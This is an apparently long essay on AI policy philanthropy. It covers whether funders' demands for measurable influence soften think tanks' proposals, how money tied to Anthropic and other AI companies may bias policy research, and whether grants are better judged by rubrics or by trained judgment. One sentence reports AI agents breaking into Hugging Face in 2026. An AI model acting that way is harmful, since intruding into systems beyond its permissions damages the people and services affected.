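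Talking about extinction has since become more normal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes bills in the US and the UK that would ban superintelligence. A group that avoided the subject in 2023 might have been right about the politics then. Soares's friend made this point about SB 1047, noting that the fact that courage worked in 2025 didn't prove it would have worked two years earlier.

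Some groups still hold back from the strongest proposals. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the pair for taking the problem seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He might have been protecting his access to Republicans, or he might have thought the bill was bad. He had already called for an enforceable AI agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi, so he wasn't opposed to ambitious policies in general.

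### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which gave safety groups a good opportunity if they badly needed a success to report. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the draft's main safety requirements. Large developers of the most advanced AI would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face penalties. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it included a three-year *preemption*, or override, of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

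Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the draft because of preemption, according to *The Flood* (2026) by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and liked the draft. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the groups made two tactical choices. They held out for a better deal, which they believed growing public concern and new state laws would bring. They had also formed a broad alliance against preemption the year before, with partners such as labor unions and child-safety groups, most of whom would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety.

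This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups will take whatever officials offer. They could have reported a federal law with audits as a major success, and attacking a sympathetic member of Congress put their access at risk. Leicht's complaint is almost the opposite of MIRI's. He fears that politicians who care about safety will stop suggesting compromises if doing so brings hostile advertising campaigns.

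The groups may also have rejected the draft because they thought it was bad. Bullock calls it the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. Its preemption clause could block existing state laws and any stronger ones that states might pass by 2029, when the risks will probably be greater. He expects that most people in AI safety would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only the three existing state laws on catastrophic risks.

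The groups may also have lost little by rejecting the draft, since Leicht thinks it was very unlikely to pass. If Congress had overridden the state laws, groups that had helped pass them would have lost some of their best evidence of influence. A group that cared only about its record of influence could therefore have had reasons to oppose the draft.

The advertisements did soften the warning. By Leicht's account, they left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Voters who saw them would not have learned that the organization was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In this case, the incentive to change the subject came from allies and voters, not from the officials think tanks are supposed to be trying to please.

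### Are the neglected ideas the unwelcome ones?

If pressure to be influential screened out unwelcome ideas, the good proposals that nobody promotes would probably be mostly ones that officials or companies dislike. A 2025 list by Green-Lowe allows a rough check. It contains eleven "orphaned" policies that he considered worthwhile but that nobody had developed properly and presented to decision-makers.

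AI companies would probably welcome one idea on the list, a promise not to prosecute them under antitrust law for meeting to discuss safety standards. An international crisis hotline and more public money for safety research also seem fairly uncontroversial. Other ideas would meet more resistance, such as making developers strictly liable for harm, requiring them to carry insurance, or banning some autonomous weapons. Several of the less controversial ideas had no more support than the more controversial ones.

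Green-Lowe's simpler explanation was that researchers rarely write the text of a law or contract, and there are too few advocates to do it for them. In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies promise to share very large profits with the rest of humanity. It suggested brackets for how much they would share, but nobody drafted a clause that a company could add to its charter.

Some evidence also supports screening. Green-Lowe did not consider transparency rules orphaned, because several bills in Congress already contained them. Such rules are among the easiest for companies to accept. His list is also a poor guide to the most unpopular ideas. He was looking for projects that researchers could usefully take up, so proposals that seemed hopeless may be missing from it.

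*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a group of much stronger policies, which could include a ban on AI research, as getting very little effective funding. Outsiders can see that an idea isn't being funded but usually can't see why, and the paper's author couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy opposed these policies, felt uncomfortable going beyond what was politically acceptable, or had some other reason.

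### What would show that funding caused the softening?

A group might make a mild proposal for at least five reasons, and its published reports would look much the same in each case. The differences between these reasons should become visible when circumstances change.

| Reason for a mild proposal | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The funder rewards measured influence | Proposals become bolder when the funder stops asking for evidence of influence |
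| The group fears losing access | Groups that rarely meet officials are bolder, whoever funds them |
| Staff sincerely prefer small steps | Staff recommend the same thing in confidence |
| Staff come from cautious backgrounds, such as government | Proposals change when the staff change, even with the same funder |
| The donor has strong opinions | Proposals follow the donor's views, including toward bolder policies |

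Researchers could compare a group's proposals before and after a grant, but they would also need to track similar groups, because political changes could alter proposals too. Suppose ten groups receive grants that require evidence of influence, and ten similar groups receive grants that don't. Beforehand, six in each set call for licensing AI developers. Two years later, three of the groups that must report influence still call for it, compared with five of the others. Support fell by one group even without the requirement, so the requirement would account for a drop of two groups rather than three. With only twenty groups, a difference of two could easily be chance.

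Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI policy. ControlAI offers a before-and-after account of a single organization. It campaigned on more familiar topics while it was looking for money, then concentrated on superintelligence once it had some. This fits the idea that secure funding makes a group more candid. But Alfour also says ControlAI changed its methods because the traditional ones had unclear results, and he has an interest in presenting the change as a break from other people's timidity.

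Researchers could also confidentially survey staff about what they would recommend if a government were certain to accept it, and compare the answers with what their organizations publish. For AI policy, the only evidence of such private views is anecdotal, like the accounts of Leahy, Alfour and Soares. The best evidence of this kind comes from Smith's interviews with health researchers, some of whom told policymakers much less than they believed.

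A gap between policy researchers' private and published views would show softening but not whether funders' measures caused it, since fear of losing access to government would produce the same gap. If the measures were the cause, the gap should be wider at groups that must show influence to have their funding renewed, and it might grow as the renewal date approaches. Anyone studying the gap would also have to allow for ordinary disagreement among colleagues, because a report by ten people won't match what each would have written alone.

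No study appears to have compared AI policy groups that have core funding with those that have project funding. A simple comparison would be misleading because groups with core funding might be more cautious to begin with, given what Coefficient Giving expects of applicants for general support. Following groups that moved from project to core funding while keeping the same funder and most of their staff would be more informative. If their proposals became bolder, the donor's opinions and the staff's backgrounds would be unlikely explanations.

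## Does dependence on AI companies make policy analysis friendlier to them?

An AI policy organization may depend on AI companies to adopt its proposals, or it may depend on money from the companies, their staff or their shareholders. Either kind of dependence could make its analysis friendlier to the companies, and the money could do so even if nobody measured influence. There is good evidence from medical research that sponsors affect conclusions, but there seems to be no comparable study of AI policy. In a recent public test, organizations with indirect financial links to Anthropic harshly criticized its proposals.

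### When the company has to agree

Responsible scaling policies came partly from outside the AI companies. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, promoted them in 2023 and advised companies on them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and thanked the group for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. METR can fairly count this as an achievement, but each company was free to adopt only the parts it found acceptable. The companies would probably have rejected even a very good proposal to stop training larger models until outside inspectors approved.

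A funder who counts company adoptions lets the companies decide which research counts as successful. Suppose they accept safety measures that cost less than 1% of their budget and reject the rest. A measure that costs 0.5% and prevents one accident in a hundred would count as a success, but one that costs 2% and prevents one in three would not. Governments also dislike expensive measures, but they can require others to pay for them.

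Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of its scaling policy, has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. This approach is reasonable if many such measures together greatly reduce risk. But it excludes measures meant to slow companies down, which some safety groups think are most needed.

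Companies' consent can also matter for laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this in a reply to a critic on 7 December 2026, reproduced in full in the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网, 2026). Amodei thought SB 1047 was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company could stay neutral. The legislator behind its successor, SB 53, had to compromise until a large company other than Anthropic could stay neutral. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other leading companies already followed. A group that had persuaded companies to adopt those practices could count the same idea twice, first as a company commitment and then as a law.

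Amodei was defending his own company's record, so his account needs some caution. He also says that passing SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. If that is right, proposals that companies could accept led to ones they would have resisted earlier. A funder who looked only at the passage of SB 53 would have undervalued it.

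### How much of the money comes from AI

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that he owns between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion at its January 2026 valuation. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic went public in November, that stake would be worth about $12 billion to $38 billion, although new shares have probably diluted it. These estimates are unofficial, and the range is wide because outsiders know little about his stake.

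The site also reports that Moskovitz moved $500 million of his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. He presumably can no longer profit personally from those shares. But if the vehicle still holds them, the amount it can give away rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

Coefficient Giving's donors are also becoming more varied. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that the organization directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, roughly a fifth of its total. Many future donors may work in AI, because Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away a great deal. Most of the sums below come from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), and the smallest comes from Fortune (2026).

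| Source of money | Commitment | Approximate value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the November 2026 offer price | Pollard |
| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, for a Public Benefit Fund announced in October 2026 | $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | Olson |
| OpenAI Foundation | A 26% stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | Olson |
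| Anthropic | Work on AI's effects on jobs | $200 million | Olson |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety rules | $20 million by March 2026 | Transformer |
| Anthropic | $10,000 each for at least 400 nonprofits that host its fellows, announced by June 2026 | $4 million | Fortune |

The founders' pledge is worth about three times as much at the offer price as it was in March, when Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion. Staff have also promised to donate. Anthropic says roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching, and the company offered early employees three dollars for each dollar they gave. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money can have affected policy research so far.

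Most of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, but that would still allow research grants. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so a think tank that took the fund's money would be closer to Anthropic than one that took money from a former employee.

Even a small share of the new AI fortunes would greatly increase funding for AI policy organizations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes might add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He was using a model by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that assumed donors would spend 10% of their new charitable assets each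 year. If 1% of the $40 billion went to AI policy organizations, they would receive $400 million a year, more than 30 times what GovAI spent in 2025.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is starting to depend on how much investors think AI companies are worth. One example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI hired Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach.

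Suppose a think tank gets 30% of its income from people who give away Anthropic shares each year. If the think tank helped pass a licensing law that halved the share price, and its donors kept giving the same number of shares, it would lose 15% of its income. Its director might make this calculation even if its researchers never do. The problem would be smaller if donors sold their shares, invested the proceeds elsewhere and gave from those investments. Public trading should make that easier once employees are allowed to sell.

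### Complaints from both sides

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer also cites a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expected donors from the AI industry to prefer charities that suit them. In Transformer's view, Anthropic's employees are unlikely to give much to PauseAI or MIRI, and more likely to support model evaluations, technical safety research and what it calls pragmatic governance work.

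Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accuses allies of Anthropic of paying for warnings about AI. In Crozier's account the money makes groups more alarming, whereas Elmore thinks it keeps the most demanding proposals from getting support. Both could be partly right if donors like strong warnings and moderate remedies. But donors who sincerely believe in both would give in much the same way, so we can't tell from the pattern of grants whether anyone is protecting a company.

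Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said it also shares information and many priorities with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic do have close personal ties. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Such ties might help Anthropic, but they also mean many of the people involved cared about AI safety before they had shares to protect.

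Conflict-of-interest rules vary widely. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually much stricter in practice and had declined some donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies when Transformer checked in March. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from companies that build the most advanced AI and currently also from their employees.

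These rules are better at stopping direct payments than indirect ones. Tarbell can turn down a donation from an Anthropic employee, but Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving. If the employee gave to Coefficient Giving instead, some of the money could still reach Transformer. An intermediary weakens the link between donor and grantee because the donor no longer chooses who gets the money, but it would weaken the link less if it worried about losing the donor.

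Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. Under a narrow reading of the rule, a nonprofit that owns no shares could qualify as a reviewer even if most of its budget came from large shareholders.

### What sponsors do to research

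Medical researchers have spent decades studying whether funding biases research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different sponsors. Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favorable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable overall conclusions 34% more often. If half of the other studies had favorable conclusions, about two-thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

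The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The difference in results may come from comparing a drug with a weak alternative, choosing convenient outcomes or leaving bad results unpublished. Some of it could also be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. But the sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which is harder to explain innocently.

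Reviews of existing research resemble think tank reports more closely, because both mostly involve interpreting evidence that others have collected. In 2013 Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined 18 conclusions from published reviews on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Of the 12 conclusions from reviews with no reported conflict of interest, 10 were that the drinks could be a risk. Of the 6 from reviews with disclosed financial ties to the food industry, 5 were that the evidence was insufficient. The sample is tiny, and the industry may have chosen scientists who already doubted the link. Still, bias in AI policy research seems likely to take the same form, because researchers can nearly always say that more evidence is needed.

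Evidence on technology companies is weaker. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. It compared the companies' methods with the tobacco industry's but didn't test whether funded academics reached friendlier conclusions than unfunded ones.

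In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, listed 329 papers on policy questions important to Google and said the company had supported them directly or indirectly. Google called the list misleading, partly because it included work from any organization that Google had ever donated to. The watchdog had itself taken money from Oracle, which was then fighting Google in court. The list also had no comparison group, so it mainly shows that company money was common.

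The medical evidence makes some bias in company-funded AI policy research likely, but it is little help in estimating how large the bias would be. A drug company usually pays for a study of its own product and can lose a lot of money if the study goes badly. An Anthropic employee who gives a think tank core funding usually won't choose its questions, and may want strict rules for the whole industry. On the other hand, conclusions in policy research depend more on judgment, and the field has no equivalent of a trial registry, where researchers must state in advance what they will measure.

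### New America and Google

The best-known case of a technology company's money affecting a think tank began in June 2017, when the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for abusing its dominance in search. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets team studying monopolies at the Washington think tank New America, posted a statement praising the fine and urging American regulators to act. New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016.

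That August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, he was unhappy with the statement. The statement disappeared from the website and came back a few hours later. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave. Lynn said Google's money was the reason. The newspaper also published an email Slaughter had sent Lynn the year before about a conference that featured critics of Google. In it, she warned him that he was "imperiling funding for others".

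Slaughter denied removing the team because of its views on Google. She said Lynn had repeatedly refused to follow New America's standards of openness and cooperation with colleagues, and she told him by email that the decision was not based on the content of his work. Google denied any part in the split. Lynn's team had criticized large technology companies for years while at New America.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Lynn may have been a difficult colleague largely because he kept upsetting a donor. The earlier email is strong evidence that Slaughter worried about Google's money, but it doesn't show that Google asked for anything. A donor can influence a director without making threats if the director already knows what might annoy it.

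New America's output changed even though nobody had to change a conclusion. The team left and continued its work as the independent Open Markets Institute, so the public kept its research, but New America lost its most prominent critics of Google. Funding based on measured influence might even have protected the team. Open Markets was getting attention from senators and journalists at the time, and a funder who rewarded New America for that attention would have given it a reason to keep the team.

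### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check each company and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

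The draft was a good test of whether groups with links to Anthropic would go easy on it. The most detailed early criticism appeared in Transformer, where Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. He compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after releasing their own draft in June. Anthropic's version was weaker in several ways:

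- Evaluators would need no license and would not have to meet any federal standards.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never update the rules, so any strengthening would need another act of Congress.

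Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. Bullock, the legal researcher, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. His objection also applies to think tanks, because a think tank with core funding still wants its grant renewed, just as an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings still wants the company to hire it again.

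At least two of these critics had financial links to Anthropic's investors. Transformer's link was through Coefficient Giving, and Encode's was through Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donor, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Both still attacked the company publicly within days of the leak.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill only translated the company's published proposals into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino said the risk thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. He promised to revise the section overriding state laws. Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the main problem, because a government facing an irreversible danger has to be able to block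 a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

Amodei later admitted more in the reply published by 凤凰网, saying that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and that it overrode state law too broadly. He took responsibility but said he hadn't read it himself. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors. He said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

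Amodei also conceded that Anthropic isn't free of bias, but he asked critics not to assume that every disagreement reflects its commercial interests. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models might approve them carelessly, while one that has to justify its decisions in court might be more rigorous. This is a serious argument, and a think tank with no company money could make it too. It doesn't really address Mowshowitz's worry about speed, since a court can also review an emergency order after the agency has issued it.

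The episode counts against the idea that indirect funding buys silence. It is weaker evidence about subtler effects, partly because this draft was fairly easy to criticize. A stronger bill was already before Congress, other safety advocates were attacking the draft, and the critics could accuse Anthropic of failing to live up to its own principles. A careful case for breaking up the company or banning its next model would be stronger evidence if it came from a group with Anthropic-linked money. We also don't know which groups read the draft and decided to say nothing.

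The critics may also have gained from their criticism, since a group could report Anthropic's promise to change its text to a funder as evidence of influence. Funders who count how often companies adopt a group's proposals can therefore reward groups for confronting a company, but only when the groups ask for something the company is willing to concede.

### What nobody has shown

Nobody has shown that Coefficient Giving rejected an applicant to protect Anthropic, or that an AI policy group changed a conclusion to please a donor with shares in the company. Neither possibility has been ruled out. A group's public criticism of Anthropic can't settle the matter, because the group might attack a particular bill and still avoid a research question that would threaten the whole company.

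A comparison between companies would be more informative. Researchers could remove the names from similar proposals by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ask independent experts to rate how strict each is. They could then check whether groups with Anthropic-linked money had judged Anthropic's proposals more kindly than equally strict ones from the other two companies, and whether other groups had done the same. If the linked groups were gentler only toward Anthropic, a general preference for moderate rules would not explain it. The difference might still reflect trust in people they know rather than concern about money.

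Such a study would require data on who pays whom, which is already hard to get. Gifts from individual employees may never appear on a think tank's website, and donations through an intermediary can hide the source of the money. It would be best to record which groups have these links before employees can sell their shares in spring 2027, because few well-funded groups may be without them afterwards.

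## Should funders score influence, judge it, or pay for something else?

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until its money ran out, wants AI funders to write down their criteria, assign points to them and publish the results. One AI grantmaker told him that groups would game such targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless congressional meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could add a factor for meeting quality, and keep adding factors until the total roughly tracked what they cared about. If a score still looked wrong, they could overrule it and write down why.

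He had used such a system himself during five years of work on yearly grant rounds for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A program that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. When a result couldn't be counted, independent judges checked for features the organizers had described in advance. Everyone could see the final scores.

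Green-Lowe thinks unwritten criteria hide bias. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and suspects the staff favor research because they understand it and like the people who do it. If they had to write down how much research was worth, others could at least object. He says that if funders had told him in 2023 what they expected for $2 million, he might have turned down the job or planned differently. He estimates that hiring two people to write rubrics would have cost Open Philanthropy about half a percent of what it spent on AI governance.

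These are good reasons to publish criteria, but they don't show that influence should be one of them. The European AI & Society Fund publishes its criteria but gives past impact few of the points, while Open Philanthropy considered influence without using points. Goodhart's law is mainly a problem for another part of his proposal, that funders should check how many meetings, papers, videos or laws a grant produces per dollar.

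### Kitchens, shelters and policy advice

Green-Lowe compares his rubric to a food inspector's checklist. Restaurants know inspectors will look for dirty dishes and expired food, and for most of them, faking clean dishes is no easier than washing them. When he assessed homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and large enough. A shelter that raised its score by putting more people in decent beds had done what the funder wanted.

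Like vaccination counts, both checklists rely on prior knowledge. People already knew that dirty dishes make people ill and that sleeping in a bed is better than sleeping on a pavement. A funder can't tell from a confirmed list of briefings whether the officials heard good advice.

Confirming the briefings is also difficult. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, drew on about five years of work with advocacy campaigns in rich and poor countries. Much of the campaigners' work consisted of conversations, often in private. Usually nobody else could confirm what had been said, and either side might have a reason to exaggerate or understate the effect, so an evaluator might not know which way the accounts were biased. A score for the quality of meetings would therefore depend largely on the word of the group that wants the grant, or of officials who like the group.

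Adding measures helps only if they go wrong in different ways. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects won't stop cheating if they can cheat on every test. Briefings, citations, press coverage and adopted amendments probably all increase when a proposal is easy to accept. If a funder averaged ten such measures, much of the luck would cancel out, but the bias toward easily accepted proposals would remain. Adding one measure that doesn't depend on officials' approval, such as an outside check of the evidence, would probably do more good than adding five that do.

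Green-Lowe also gives a reason to doubt his own analogy. He says malaria funders can watch malaria rates and learn which grants worked, but AI governance funders get very little feedback of this kind, so their staff can't have learned much from experience. Rubrics have the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether a briefing is worth three points or eight, and hardly any data will show whether they were right.

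His checklist would suit some parts of policy work better. A funder could check whether a draft bill defines its terms, whether the cost estimates have sources and whether a group discloses its donors. All of these would be hard to fake.

Green-Lowe argues that with a five-page rubric and a million-dollar grant, inflating the results usually wouldn't be worth a group's time. He may be right about deliberate tricks, but a group can also raise its score by choosing an easier proposal, which takes no extra effort and may feel like good political sense.

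### The case for trained judgment

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt would probably reject the comparison with shelters. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argued that the methods funders use to evaluate services such as food banks are almost useless for advocacy. They compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both lasted more than a decade, spent heavily and won over parts of the business world. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought luck might be the main reason for the difference. If so, a funder who scored the two campaigns by their results would have learned little about which was better run.

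They also distrusted interim goals, such as a target for the number of lawmakers who co-sponsor a bill. Passing a modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the campaigners and alert their opponents. A tactic may also stop working, as flooding Congress with phone calls did once everyone started doing it.

Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to hire evaluators who know the politics of an issue and have contacts they trust. Like intelligence analysts, these evaluators would piece together a picture from unreliable sources. They would judge whole organizations rather than single campaigns, by whether they attract good people, notice when conditions change and drop tactics that no longer work. Funders would spread their money over many unlikely bets, accept that most would fail, and judge them all together over as long a period as possible.

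A calculation with invented figures shows why the long period matters. Suppose a good group has a 10% chance of a major success each year and a mediocre one has a 5% chance. After a three-year grant, 73% of the good groups and 86% of the mediocre ones will have had no success, so a funder that dropped every group without one would lose almost three-quarters of the good ones. After ten years the shares would be 35% and 60%, a more useful difference but still not a very reliable guide.

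Looking at many grants together also gives a donor some idea of whether its program is working. In three years, 20 good groups would have about six major successes between them, compared with about three for 20 mediocre groups. But the donor couldn't tell from these totals which groups to renew.

Teles and Schmitt returned to their article in 2023, in an interview published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Teles said they had written it to help people resist bad demands from funders. He compared political success to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates need to have a bullet ready but chance mostly decides when it fires. He said he was "not a complete measurement nihilist". As a donor, he would want to know what a group measured to improve its own work, though he worried that those measurements would become an audit once a donor looked at them. Schmitt thought many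 evaluations were just self-justification, and advised funders to ask about things they didn't already know.

This case for judgment rests on examples, none of which compares trained evaluators with a scoring table. It also doesn't solve the problem of correctness, since Teles and Schmitt think funders are really paying for influence. A skilled evaluator could accurately report that a very well-run group was about to get a harmful law passed. It would help more to adopt a practice they admire at many conservative foundations, where staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking them for metrics.

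### Whom the judges know

Funders who rely on judgment may favor people they already know. Teles and Schmitt accept that people can judge their rivals too harshly and their friends too generously, but they think people in a field usually have a fairly accurate idea of who does good work.

This is less reassuring in a small field. Buffardi and colleagues repeatedly found a core group of people who had spent much of their careers on one issue, moving between governments, charities and funders. If an evaluator asks three of them for independent opinions, the three may have worked together. AI safety funding seems similar. Green-Lowe looked up the grantmaking staff of five funders and found almost nobody who had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism, the movement from which much of the field grew, and nobody who had made grants elsewhere.

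Green-Lowe thinks a rubric would help because staff would have to lie to give a favorite a high score, and most charity workers would hate to do that. This is plausible when the score depends on how many apartments a program provided, but somebody can give a friend four out of five for "political aptitude" without feeling dishonest. Manheim warns that managers can apply metrics selectively to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

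Funders who prefer judgment could still borrow some of the discipline of a rubric without counting meetings. Staff could disclose their ties to applicants, write down their reasons before seeing their colleagues' ratings, and include a reviewer from outside the field.

### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim describes several ways to design metrics that are harder to exploit. He supports them with arguments and examples rather than trials. The table's applications to AI policy are hypothetical.

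| Design | What a funder might do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Keep quiet about which signs of influence it counts | Groups work them out from who gets renewed |
| Randomization | Pick the indicators or reports to examine by lot | The draw gives too much weight to something trivial |
| Diversification | Combine briefings, citations, expert reviews and other measures | Most of the measures reward the same thing |
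| After-the-fact criteria | Set the final weights once the results are in | Staff choose weights that suit their favorites |
| Limited rewards | Require a minimum and give no credit for exceeding it | Groups do the minimum and no more |

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not how it will be measured, as with an exam that has new questions each year. Many AI funders already keep their applicants fairly uncertain, and Green-Lowe complained that he couldn't tell what he was supposed to achieve. Groups that have to guess may also be more cautious than necessary, as British universities seem to have been with their case studies.

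A funder that chose its criteria after the work was done could ignore a number that groups had obviously inflated. Manheim suggests fixing part of the measure beforehand and having somebody without a stake in the decision choose the rest. Applicants might still think the process unfair, and they would have to wait longer to find out what the funder valued.

A minimum may be the most useful of these designs for AI policy. Manheim mentions a limit on airline crews' working hours, which airlines may have turned into a target by scheduling crews right up to it. A think tank that treated its minimum as a target would do little harm. If its funder asked for five serious conversations with relevant officials, the think tank could hold five and go back to its research. But the minimum has to be low. If the only relevant ministry refused to meet a critic, it could effectively veto the critic's funding.

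### Asking for an account instead of a number

*Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020) describes how aid agencies could hold staff to account when numbers are misleading. Besides counting how many patients recover, hospitals discuss difficult cases and ask whether the doctor's decisions made sense, because some doctors treat sicker people. Armies also review decisions after a retreat, because retreating may have been the right move.

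An AI policy group could likewise explain why it stopped supporting a bill, what it knew at the time and what it would do differently. Its funder and some experienced peers would judge the explanation. Honig would still use numbers for tasks that suit them, such as delivering vaccines. An AI policy funder could similarly count the people who complete a fellowship but ask researchers for written explanations.

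Honig wants agencies to trust their staff unless they have a reason not to. On a USAID project in Liberia that worked largely this way, a procurement employee asked suppliers for bribes. Other local staff found out and told him he was ruining things for everyone, and he reportedly changed his behavior. Honig thinks a system of controls would probably have missed the fraud. This is a single story, though, and a less united team might have kept quiet.

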